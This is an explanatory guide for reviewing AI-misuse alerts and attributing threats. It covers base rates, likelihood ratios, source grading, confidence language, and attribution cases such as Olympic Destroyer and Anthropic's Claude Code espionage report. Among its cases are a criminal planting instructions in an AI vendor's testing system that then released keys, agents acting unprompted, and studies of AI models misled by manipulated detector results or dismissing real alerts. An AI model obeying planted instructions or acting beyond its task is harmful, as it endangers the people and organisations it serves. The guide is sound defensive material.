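On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow (Korducki, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, 2025). Since 1981, the KGB's main objective had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman (National Security Archive, 2018). But Petrov had learned to expect a real attack to be massive, and later recalled thinking that nobody starts a war with only five missiles (Daily Kos, *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago*, 2013). Investigators eventually attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected off clouds.

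Accounts of what Petrov did next differ. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* says he dismissed the readings and did not report them. Wikipedia's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident* says he suspected a false alarm and waited for corroborating evidence, which never came. The evidence about his reasoning rests largely on his own memory and is much thinner than the US records from 1980.

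Petrov's belief that a real attack would be massive helped him reach the right answer. In November 1979, the same belief would have made the false warning more convincing, and it would fail completely against an enemy who started small. Checking a different kind of sensor would have worked in all of these cases. In the hospital case, the equivalent is asking the hospital group.

### Where precedent runs out

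A new kind of attack has no past cases. Axelsson notes that detectors built to match known attacks struggle with unknown ones, and reviewers who rely on records of past cases have the same weakness. These records are also incomplete because they contain only the threats that somebody recognised.

Memorable cases can distort the estimate. A reviewer who has just read about the student handcuffed over a bag of crisps may be too quick to dismiss an alert, and one who has just read about the Antioch High School shooting may be too quick to escalate it. Writing down how many past alerts were real, before reading the stories, makes a single case less likely to dominate the estimate.

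Attackers can also exploit precedent. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. An attacker can also gradually train a detector of unusual behaviour to accept theirs as normal. Hart and Goldwater worried about a military version, in which stray data would confuse the command posts just before a real attack. Similarly, a patient thief could open several accounts with the AI provider and describe harmless requests as authorised hospital tests. If reviewers dismissed all the resulting alerts without checking, they would later be judging new alerts against past cases the thief had staged.

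When the reviewer finds no useful precedent, the entry should explain why:

| Situation | What to write | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has searched the records | "Not searched" | The rate for a wider group, until someone searches |
| A search found nothing comparable | "No precedent found", with the records and dates searched | The rate for a wider group, with a wider range |
| Similar cases exist but nobody checked the outcomes | "Precedent unverified", with the number of cases | The rate for a wider group; the unchecked cases do not count as harmless |
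| There is no sensible wider group | "Base rate unknown" | None; the reviewer relies on the evidence and the possible harm |

None of these entries means zero. The reconstruction of the June 1980 alerts suggests that the checklists had no option for officers who didn't trust the system and didn't know why it was behaving as it was. Without that option, a reviewer has to choose between "real" and "false" before knowing enough to justify either.

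For the hospital alert, the past-cases row could read: "The base rate is 1.8%, based on all of this detector's alerts, with a plausible range of 1% to 3.5%. Twelve earlier alerts named a hospital. Reviewers checked three, which were all authorised tests, and the other nine are unverified. Unlike most past alerts, this one includes a named target and a start time."

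## Testing the evidence for the classification

The reviewer of the hospital alert has a claim to test, three innocent explanations for the same messages, and a base rate of 1.8%. For the evidence row of the checklist, the reviewer looks for facts that distinguish the threat from those explanations and works out how much each fact should change the estimated probability that the threat is real.

### Four stages and 13 checks

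Reviewers often stop at the first fact that seems decisive. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) describes an analyst who dismissed an alert about a computer contacting a criminal server because the exchange contained only ten packets. "Its below 50," the analyst wrote. The SOC had no such limit for that kind of alert; the number came from a rule of thumb for repeated password-guessing attacks. A senior analyst had judged that the alert deserved escalation.

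Past cases can mislead analysts in the same way. Two analysts dismissed an alert for the Dridex malware after seeing many false alarms from the same type of rule. Another analyst said such alerts were "never interesting for us", but collected more evidence and escalated the alert. Colleagues who also collected more evidence found that the alert was related to another one that deserved escalation.

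Kersten and colleagues wanted junior analysts to look at more than one clue. At a commercial security operations center in Eindhoven, an analyst with over four years' experience worked through ten alerts and noted every piece of information that helped. Two more senior analysts tried the resulting process on other alerts and sent back corrections until all three agreed. The final process has 13 checks in four stages, and in a small experiment, analysts who used it judged more alerts correctly. It covers network alerts, so the right-hand column below adapts it to flagged conversations.

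| Stage | Check for a network alert | Equivalent for a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Is the detection rule specific, or could ordinary traffic easily set it off? | Did the detector react to a named target and a request for attack code, or only to a word such as "exploit"? |
| Relevance | When did someone write or last update the rule? | Which version of the detector produced the alert, and have engineers changed it since? |
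| Relevance | Has the SOC agreed to monitor this part of the network? | Do the provider's policies cover this conduct? |
| Related alerts | How often has this alert appeared before, and why? | How often were similar alerts real, and what caused the false ones? |
| Related alerts | Which other alerts involve the same machines at about the same time? | Has the detector flagged this user's other conversations, or other accounts that asked about the same target? |
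| Context | What do the connection logs and other logs contain? | What do the full conversation and the account's login records contain? |
| Context | How much data did each side send, what was in it, and did the target reply? | What did the user ask for, and what did the assistant actually supply? |
| Context | What kind of machine is the target, and could this attack work on it? | Does the target exist, who owns it, and could the plan work against it? |
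| Context | Did the target machine behave differently afterwards? | Has anything unusual happened at the target since the conversation? |
| Evidence of attack | Which attack is this, with which tools, and what would it achieve? | What is the user trying to do, with which tools, and how would it cause harm? |
| Evidence of attack | Is the other party an attacker, or a known scanner, backup or software update? | Is the user a known tester or student, or someone with no known reason to ask? |
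| Evidence of attack | Did the attack succeed? | Has the user tried the plan or mentioned a result? |
| Evidence of attack | How much does this attack matter to this particular customer? | Which of the provider's rules for escalation does the case meet? |

Some of these checks overlap with other rows of the checklist, so a reviewer can copy across any answers they already have. For example, the alert's history supplies the base rate, and the question about the attacker belongs partly to the source row.

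Kersten and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds, so the process specifies what an analyst should collect but not how many worrying answers justify escalation. Without a threshold, one analyst completed almost every check on a harmless scan and found nothing wrong, but mistakenly escalated it because a single check had too little evidence. Counting answers does not work because some facts matter far more than others.

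In the hospital case, the provider's records cover relevance and related alerts, but the reviewer does not yet know whether the addresses in the messages belong to the hospital group, whether anyone has tried the login page, or whether the user really is a tester.

### Record, summary and inference

Reviewers usually see a summary written by an AI system along with the raw data, and they draw conclusions from that summary. If the case file combines the data, the summary and the reviewer's conclusions in one paragraph, the next reader cannot tell which parts are observations.

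*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts at US intelligence agencies to distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

When reviewing an alert from an AI detector, it makes sense to separate the raw record, the detector's summary and the reviewer's inference. Suppose the hospital alert arrived with the summaries in the middle column.

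| Raw record | Detector's summary | Reviewer's inference |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked which backup systems hospitals of that size usually run | "Researching ransomware targets" | The user may want to disable the backups, or may be planning what a test should cover |
| The user asked the assistant to adapt a script that tests a login page for a known flaw | "Attempted to exploit login page" | The user wants to know whether the page has the flaw, but there is no sign that anyone ran the script |
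| The user wrote that the hospital group had hired their employer | "Authorised security test" | The claim may be true, but a thief would also have reason to make it |

Each summary goes further than the record. "Attempted to exploit" describes preparation as an attempt, although the assistant declined to adapt the script. "Authorised" makes the case seem less serious by presenting a stranger's claim as fact. A reviewer who reads only the summaries could make either mistake.

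The reviewer can check the evidence by opening the original messages and linking each entry in the evidence row to the message or log line it came from. If the original is missing, the reviewer can write "summary only" beside the entry.

### Grading the source and the information

A source's track record doesn't settle whether a particular report is true, so armies and intelligence services often grade the source's reliability separately from the credibility of the information. The Admiralty scale, also called the NATO scale, uses a letter for the source and a number for the information. For example, "B2" means a usually reliable source reported something that is probably true.

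In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains finishing an intelligence course how they interpreted these grades. For each letter and number on its own, the captains estimated the chance that a report with that grade was true.

| Source | Meaning | Average estimate | Information | Meaning | Average estimate |
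|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 86% | 1 | Confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B | Usually reliable | 73% | 2 | Probably true | 79% |
| C | Fairly reliable | 57% | 3 | Possibly true | 61% |
| D | Not usually reliable | 36% | 4 | Doubtfully true | 38% |
| E | Unreliable | 18% | 5 | Improbable | 21% |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | – | 6 | Truth cannot be judged | – |

The averages look sensible, but the captains disagreed widely. Their estimates ran from 40% to 80% for a "fairly reliable" (C) source and from about 15% to 70% for a "not usually reliable" (D) one. A D from one captain could therefore indicate a more reliable source than a C from another. Samet had already excluded 12 officers whose answers were incoherent, so disagreement in ordinary use may be wider. Each captain's answers were fairly stable when they repeated the exercise two weeks later, so the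 problem arises mainly when one person writes the grade and another reads it.

Army doctrine told officers to judge the letter (the source's reliability) and the number (the information's accuracy) independently. Samet gave the 37 captains one grade and asked how likely each possible value of the other was. Only ten treated the two as independent. The rest expected an A to come with a 1, a B with a 2, and so on. When the grades conflicted, the captains gave more weight to the information than to its source. On average, they gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source about a 75% chance of being true, but an improbable report from a completely reliable source less than 40%.

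Grades are also of little use if everyone picks the same one. Samet describes an Army field exercise in which Baker, McKendry and Mace found that 74% of all ratings were B2. In a follow-up study, the grades chosen by officers on an intelligence course differed from the official answers about 49% of the time for credibility and about 15% of the time for reliability. A flow diagram that led them through simple questions did not improve their ratings.

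This research is about 50 years old and concerns battlefield reports, so the percentages may not carry over to AI alerts. But verbal labels would probably cause similar confusion in any setting. Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single number for how likely the report is to be true, taking the source's record into account. A reviewer can still treat the letter and number as two separate questions, as long as they record the reasons for each grade in the file.

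In the hospital case, the provider's message log is a completely reliable source for what the user typed. But the user's reliability on whether the hospital group hired anyone is unknown, and nobody has checked the claim, so it gets an F6. A reviewer who graded the claim by the log's reliability would wrongly give the user an A.

### How far each fact should move the estimate

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence:

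likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the threat is real) ÷ (probability of the evidence if it is not)

A ratio above 1 supports the threat, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference. *More on the question ‘When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?’* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) sets out this method for forensic scientists. It follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

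The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the number of real cases with the number of false ones. The provider's detector produces 90 real alerts for every 5,000 false ones, so the starting odds are 90 ÷ 5,000 = 0.018. For each new fact:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

The ratios below are invented. A real provider would estimate them from past alerts with confirmed outcomes, and would often have to make a rough guess.

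The reviewer looks up the addresses in the user's messages and confirms that they belong to a real hospital's network. Suppose the addresses belong to a real hospital in 60% of real alerts but only 3% of false ones, because most false alerts involve coursework, practice systems or stories. This result is then 60 ÷ 3 = 20 times as likely in a real alert as in a false one. The odds that the alert is real rise to 0.018 × 20 = 0.36, and the probability to 0.36 ÷ 1.36 = 26%.

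The company that hosts the hospital group's login page logged repeated connection attempts on Tuesday night, about three days before the supposed test, from the VPN service the user relies on. If such logs would turn up in 50% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones, since some testers start early, the likelihood ratio is 5. The odds then rise to 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, and the probability to 64%. The stage is still "preparation, possibly attempt" because the reviewer can't tell from the logs whether the visitor tested the flaw.

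The hosting company does not know whether the hospital group booked a test. The group itself might later confirm a contract that names the security firm, the user and the Friday start. If that would happen in 1% of real threats and 50% of harmless cases, the likelihood ratio is 1/50. The odds of a real threat then fall from 1.8 to 1.8 ÷ 50 = 0.036, and the probability falls to 3.5%.

| What the reviewer learns | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
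|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the alert | – | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| The addresses belong to a real hospital | 20 | 0.36 | 26% |
| Independent logs contain connection attempts | 5 | 1.8 | 64% |
| The hospital group confirms the contract | 1/50 | 0.036 | 3.5% |

The contract does not rule out a threat. The user might have stolen a real tester's identity, or might plan to go further than the contract allows. A copy of the contract sent by the user would be much weaker evidence.

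A single ratio can hide which explanations a fact makes less likely, so it helps to compare each fact with every explanation on the list before settling on one ratio. A hired tester would use the hospital's real addresses just as a thief would, so the address check makes a training exercise or a novel much less likely but doesn't separate thieves from testers. After that check, testers make up most of the remaining innocent cases. The 10% figure for the logs therefore has to describe how often testers connect early, not how often students and novelists do.

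### Evidence that repeats itself

Multiplying ratios works only if each fact adds new information. Suppose the "connection logs" in the case file turn out to be part of a case summary written by an AI system, not records from the hosting company. The system took the phrase "connection attempts against hospital login page" from the user's request for a script. The reviewer has already counted that request, so the "logs" add no new evidence.

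An exact repeat would have a ratio of 1. A ratio of 1.2 allows for a small chance that the summary also drew on something new. That raises the odds only from 0.36 to 0.43, and the probability from 26% to 30%. A reviewer who mistook the summary for independent logs would have put the probability at 64%.

To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the reviewer can trace each item back to whoever or whatever first observed it. If two items lead back to the same message, they count once. The same applies when three news articles repeat one police statement, or when several security tools rely on the same list of suspicious addresses.

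The detector's own score is the easiest evidence to count twice. The base rate of 1.8% already includes the detector's flag, which has a likelihood ratio of 90% ÷ 0.5% = 180. A reviewer who multiplied by 180 again would get odds of 3.24 and a probability of 76% with no new evidence.

An unusually high score can still be informative. If the provider knows that, say, 6% of alerts with scores in that range were real, the reviewer can start from 6% instead of the general base rate of 1.8%. The 6% already takes the score into account, so the score does not count as additional evidence.

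AI reviewers also struggle to tell repeated evidence from independent evidence. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) gave language models the results of four detectors that had examined the same network traffic. The models had to name the type of attack, call the traffic harmless, or pass the case to a human. Zhang then altered the results so that one, two or three detectors gave the same wrong answer.

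With no altered results, the models were right at least 97% of the time. With one wrong detector out of four, the two main models' accuracy fell to between 50% and 72% when they answered directly, mostly because they passed cases to a human. With three wrong detectors, no model got more than 13% right, and the models adopted the false answer in about half the cases. When they did so, 95% of their explanations mentioned how many tools agreed. The models in effect counted votes, which is a poor method when one fault or attacker can change several votes at once.

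Disagreement between unaltered detectors also caused problems. On 300 samples where they disagreed, one model passed 63% to a human, although simple statistical rules got at least 99% right.

Zhang's remedy was to compare the raw traffic with known examples of each type of attack, a check that the four detectors could not influence. When three of the four detectors were wrong, models that used this check were right 84% to 88% of the time, while the same models without it were right at most 8% of the time. A fixed rule using the same check did at least as well as the models unless most of the detectors were wrong.

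The check also needs testing. When Zhang put errors into its reference examples, the models copied the check's mistakes, even when all four detectors were right. In an earlier version of the system, models also misread the check, often citing it in support of the wrong answer when it pointed to the right one. A plain entry such as "hosting company confirms connection attempts" is harder to misread than a bare score.

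Zhang used small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) and laboratory traffic from 2017. Larger models may weigh conflicting evidence better, although the 14-billion-parameter model was no less likely than a smaller one to pass a case to a human when one tool was confidently wrong. Shared faults can mislead people too. In the false alarm of November 1979, the displays at several command posts agreed because they all showed the same test data.

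### When an empty search counts against a threat

If a search would probably have found a trace if the threat were real, finding none counts against the threat. People sometimes dismiss such results by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but Thompson and Scurich (2018), in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, warn that this saying can be misleading in forensic science.

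Taroni and colleagues give an example in which police arrest a man 20 minutes after an alleged attack. The victim says she spat on his face and T-shirt several times. He says they have never met. He has worn the same T-shirt all day, and a laboratory finds only his own DNA on it. Her DNA would probably be there if her account were true, so the result supports his. If he had changed his T-shirt straight after the incident, the same result would be almost no help in deciding which account is true.

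A thorough search that finds nothing can also be neutral evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that an attacker spat on the victim, and the only question is who the attacker was. Finding no foreign DNA on the victim's T-shirt does not help the suspect, because any other attacker would have been just as likely to leave no trace.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital group's login page. With the invented figures above, connection attempts would appear in the logs in 50% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. So the logs would contain none in 50% of real cases and 90% of harmless ones:

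likelihood ratio of an empty search = 50 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.56

An empty search would lower the probability from 26% to about 17%. It would not clear the user, because half of real intruders would not have tried the page yet.

Suppose the logs go back only one hour. They would contain attempts in perhaps 5% of real cases and 1% of harmless ones. An empty result then has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 99, or about 0.96, so the probability stays at 26%. Finding attempts would still multiply the odds by five.

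A search that nobody ran provides no evidence for or against the classification. The provider cannot see the hospital group's network, so its lack of evidence about a break-in there does not suggest that the network is safe. An empty result can also come from a mistyped address, the wrong time zone or a log that stopped recording. Treating missing records as evidence of safety is a common mistake in automated review. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five AI approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned no records.

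A useful entry for a search that finds nothing includes the place and period searched, whether the search worked, and how likely it was to find something if the threat were real. "No attempts in the login page's logs from Sunday to Wednesday, complete records" is evidence, but "Nothing found" is not, because the next reader cannot tell what the reviewer looked for.

### Likelihood and confidence

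The reviewer's estimate of 64% could rest on years of checked cases or on a few guesses, and whoever acts on it needs to know which. ODNI therefore separates likelihood (how probable an event is) from confidence (how sound the basis for that judgement is). Confidence can depend on the amount and quality of the information, the logic of the argument and how well the analyst understands the subject.

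ODNI ties its likelihood terms to percentages, which avoids some of the confusion that Samet found. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For example, a hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might remember only "high confidence" and "attack".

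The National Intelligence University (2024) argues that intelligence agencies never agreed on what high, moderate and low confidence mean. All put most weight on the quality of the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate", much as the Army's field reports had defaulted to B2.

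The paper also calls likelihood and confidence "separate but not separable". An analyst could reasonably say with moderate confidence that one country will probably invade another tomorrow, but not say with low confidence that the invasion is almost certain, since weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty.

A reviewer can avoid much of this by giving a range and the reasons for it. The base rate in the hospital estimate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3.5%, which gives a result between 47% and 78% with the same two ratios. Halving the ratio for the addresses, from 20 to 10, would also lower the central estimate to 47%.

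If the logs did come from the hosting company, the evidence row could read: "It is likely (64%) that the user plans to enter the hospital group's network without permission. Confidence in this estimate is low because uncertainty in the base rate alone gives a range of 47% to 78%, the ratios are rough, and nobody has asked the hospital group about a test. A confirmed contract would lower the estimate to about 3.5%."

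## Finding out who or what is behind the threat

The reviewer of the hospital alert may conclude that an intrusion is likely without knowing who is planning it. The messages could come from the account's owner or from someone who stole the password. In the checklist's source row, the reviewer records a judgement about who or what is responsible, called an attribution, and how confident they are in it.

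### Account, person, organisation and sponsor

"Who did it?" can have several correct answers. A message comes from an account, a person types it, that person may work for an organisation, and a government or criminal client may be paying for the work. Each answer needs different evidence and supports different responses.

| Level | Typical evidence | Responses that need this level |
|---|---|---|
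| Device or account | Message logs, login records, network addresses | Blocking an address, suspending an account, disconnecting a computer |
| Person | A verified identity, a seized device, a name or nickname that the person also uses elsewhere | Banning someone from a service, naming a suspect to the police |
| Organisation | Employment records, contracts, servers or private tools that link several incidents | Complaining to an employer, suing a company, treating several incidents as one campaign |
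| Sponsor | Orders, payments, intelligence sources, a pattern of targets that serves one client | Sanctions, diplomatic protests, publicly accusing a state |

Some responses need no attribution. TaoSecurity's *Five Reasons Attribution Matters* (2014) points out that governments can pay to reduce weaknesses without knowing who might exploit them, while law enforcement, diplomacy and sanctions require identifying a culprit. Similarly, the hospital group can repair its login page without knowing who wants to get through it. Blocking an account requires very little attribution, but the person may open another, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

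In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe attribution as reducing uncertainty at three levels, rather than as a technical problem that investigators either solve or don't. Investigators ask how the attack happened (tactical), what kind of operation it was (operational), and who was responsible and why (strategic). They argue that "attribution is what states make of it", because the effort a government puts in depends on what is at stake. Similarly, a company that suspends a customer's account for a day can tolerate more doubt than one that gives a customer's name to the police.

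Doubt usually grows from one level to the next. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure which account sent some messages. Assuming each earlier conclusion is right, they are 80% sure that the account's owner typed them, 70% sure that the owner worked for a certain group, and 60% sure that the group worked for a government. The chance that all four conclusions are right is 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 33%. Investigators can sometimes identify a government without identifying any of its hackers, for example from an intercepted order. It therefore makes sense to record confidence separately for each level.

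Identifying the people behind a threat can still leave it unclear who sponsored them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the maker of the AI model Claude, describes Chinese-speaking hackers who targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. Some of the material they collected matched the interests of state intelligence, but this does not show that a government directed them.

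### The Diamond Model

Investigators often know a lot about an attack before they know anything about the attacker. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, give them a way to organise it. Each event in an intrusion has four features:

- **Adversary:** whoever is responsible. The model distinguishes the operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the customer, who benefits from it.
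- **Infrastructure:** the accounts, addresses and servers the adversary uses.
- **Capability:** the adversary's tools and techniques.
- **Victim:** the people and systems under attack.

Analysts fill in the features they know and use them to look for the rest. For example, an address in one victim's logs might lead to a server, and the server's records might lead to other victims. The adversary is usually unknown when someone first discovers an event.

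In the hospital case, the victim is the hospital group, the infrastructure is the AI account and the VPN, and the capability is a published script. The adversary is unknown, and the other three features do little to reveal who it is, because anyone can download the script and the VPN has many other customers.

Anthropic warns that, because of AI, an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. In its 2026 cases, a political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

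### Six possible sources of an AI-related alert

When a detector flags the use of an AI system, the reviewer has to consider software as well as people. There are six main possibilities:

- The account holder made the requests.
- Someone else made them with a stolen account or a stolen API key, a code that gives software access to an AI service.
- An AI agent did what its user asked.
- An agent followed instructions that an outsider had planted in something it read, such as a web page or an email.
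- An agent did something that nobody had asked for.
- The detector made a mistake, and the activity in the alert did not take place.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a case in which criminals took an API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. That activity would appear in the provider's records as the key owner's. The report also describes another criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then released the vendor's keys. A reviewer who looked only at which system released the keys would have blamed the vendor.

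Six possibilities make 15 pairs, and five kinds of record are enough to separate them all.

| Record | Explanations it separates | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The original log behind the alert | Detector error from the other five | Whether the log contains the activity that the detector flagged |
| Login and key-use records, and the owner's own account | The account holder from someone using a stolen account or key | An unfamiliar device or a sudden change in use; a denial from the owner, reached through contact details that predate the change |
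| The log of who or what took each action | A person acting directly, whether owner or thief, from all three agent explanations | Whether a person typed the request or an agent generated it |
| The user's full instructions to the agent | An agent obeying its user from an agent following planted instructions or acting unprompted | Whether the user asked for the action, directly or as part of a larger task |
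| Everything the agent read before it acted | Planted instructions from unprompted behaviour | Text from an outsider that asks for the action |

More than one of these explanations can apply. For example, a thief might use a stolen account to direct an agent, so the reviewer should check who controlled the account even when an agent took the action.

Unprompted behaviour is the hardest explanation to establish because it depends on finding no instruction that caused the behaviour. Finding none in the log is weak evidence if the log omits some of what the agent read. Engineers can test a suspicious document by running the agent several times in an isolated copy of the system, with and without the document. If the agent misbehaves only when the document is present, the document is probably the cause. The agent's explanation of its actions, like a user's, needs checking against the logs.

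The remedy depends on who or what is behind the threat. A stolen account needs a new password. Planted instructions call for removing the document that contains them and limiting what the agent can do. If an agent acted unprompted, its developer needs to know, and banning the user would not help.

### Olympic Destroyer: a forged fingerprint

In February 2018, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Within days, researchers had found features in it that earlier investigations had linked to hackers from China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

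The Russian security company Kaspersky found evidence that seemed to tie Olympic Destroyer decisively to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Programs built with Microsoft's development tools can contain a "Rich header", a hidden record of the tools that produced them. The header in Olympic Destroyer matched one from Lazarus.

But when Kaspersky investigated an affected site in South Korea, the motive and methods did not fit Lazarus. Its researchers checked each feature by hand and found that the header did not match the rest of the program. On Securelist, the company's research site, they concluded that the attackers had deliberately copied the header from Lazarus malware. Another version of the program, uploaded from France on 9 February, supported that conclusion.

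Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk told SBS that he was certain the attackers had planted the false fingerprint, but that he did not know who they were. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* also left open who was responsible, because similarities to other malware had produced many leads but no conclusive answer.

In October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, the US Department of Justice charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, over this and other cyberattacks. The British government also blamed the GRU, which it said had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The officers have not been tried, so the charges remain accusations.

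A clue's strength depends on how easily someone else could have produced it. The header's likelihood ratio seemed to favour Lazarus very strongly, because nobody else's programs had contained it. The ratio fell sharply once the researchers realised that anyone with a sample of Lazarus malware could copy the header.

### Anthropic's attribution to a Chinese state-sponsored group

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that people chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Like the user in the hospital case, the hackers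 claimed to work for legitimate security firms.

In the full report, Anthropic called the hackers a Chinese state-sponsored group but gave no confidence level and no evidence for the link to China. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the attribution, again without explaining why.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, but said he could not disclose all the evidence.

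| Published evidence | What it supports | Why it is not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| The hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups | The organisation and its sponsor | Anthropic has not published the details, and the link is only as good as the earlier attributions |
| The targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security | The sponsor | Other governments and commercial spies may want the same information, and Anthropic did not name the targets |
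| The hackers mostly worked from 9am to 6pm and took weekends off | A professional team in a particular time zone | Private companies keep the same hours, as do people in neighbouring countries |
| They appeared to stop work during a Chinese holiday | A team in China | A private team would take the same holiday, and an outsider could imitate it |

The hackers' tools were little help in identifying them, since nearly all were open-source programs that anyone could download. In December 2025, Anthropic's Logan Graham told a congressional hearing that the company's high confidence in its attribution rested on technical evidence (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

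Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence (BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*). Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that it left out indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately with partners. Publishing them would have helped defenders and might have let outsiders check the overlap with earlier Chinese groups.

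Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a major American model, where the provider was likely to catch them, when they had their own private models. She suggested that they might have wanted attention, to send a message to Washington. Kaspersky rechecked the Olympic Destroyer evidence because the clues fit poorly with the motive, but nobody has reported a forged clue in Anthropic's case.

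China denied involvement. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, criticised "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

No government or outside investigator appears to have publicly confirmed the attribution. US politicians have repeated it, but they relied on Anthropic. For example, in a December 2025 letter to the National Cyber Director, Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) quoted Anthropic's "high confidence" and asked which government agencies had investigated. Their letter and Anthropic's report therefore count as one piece of evidence.

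Later descriptions are more cautious. MITRE ATT&CK attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" actor, and the AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* calls the group's link to the Chinese state "purported". In its own 2026 report, Anthropic refers to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" but does not explain whether its wording is looser or its confidence has dropped.

In June 2026, a separate China-linked campaign used Claude Code with the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*. This weakens the argument that Chinese hackers would avoid American AI tools, but it does not show who the 2025 group was.

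The public evidence makes it fairly plausible that the hackers worked in China. It gives weaker support for the claim that the Chinese state sponsored them, because that claim depends mostly on overlaps that outsiders have not seen. The unpublished evidence may well justify Anthropic's high confidence, but a reviewer elsewhere who copied "high confidence" into a case file would be recording Anthropic's judgment without having seen the evidence behind it.

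### Writing a confidence level

A single phrase such as "high confidence, Chinese state" hides which part of the claim is well supported. A more useful entry takes one level at a time and gives the likelihood, the confidence, the reasons and what would change the judgement. For someone with only the public evidence about the 2025 campaign, it might read:

- **Location:** "The hackers probably worked in China. Our confidence is moderate because their working hours and holiday fit, but both are easy to imitate."
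- **Sponsor:** "A Chinese state agency may have directed them. Our confidence is low because we have not seen the infrastructure records. It would rise if another investigator matched those records to a known state group, and fall if a private company had used the same servers."

Confidence should rise most when a different kind of source points to the same culprit, or when a new clue would be hard to fake. Anthropic's 2026 report is easier to check. According to Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026), the report links one group of hackers to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and includes indicators that other security teams can use. Microsoft had already published its own findings on one of the group's methods.

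"Unknown" is often the right entry for the source, especially early on. It fits when two or more candidates explain the evidence about equally well, or when the only evidence is something anyone could have copied. Naming the wrong source can do more damage than naming none, because an innocent account holder might face a ban or a visit from the police while the real attacker carries on.

A source recorded as "unknown" may still be identified later. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that investigators have identified the culprits behind much of the significant activity, although the work is still tedious. A reviewer who writes "unknown" should therefore also note who holds the records that could identify the source.

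### Who is using the hospital account?

The provider's login records show that the account's holder used one laptop for the first 15 days. Four days ago someone logged in from a different computer, and all 62 messages about the hospital group were sent from it. Both computers connected through the VPN, so the records don't show where either of them was.

The new computer could mean that someone stole the account, that an intruder bought a new machine, or that a hired tester switched to a work machine. If the hosting company's logs are genuine, the chance of a planned intrusion is 64%. The table divides 100 such cases among the three explanations, again with invented numbers, and leaves out the few harmless cases involving students or novelists.

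| Who is using the account | Cases | Cases with a new computer | Share of all cases with a new computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder with their own account | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| An intruder with a stolen account | 24 | 22 | 44% |
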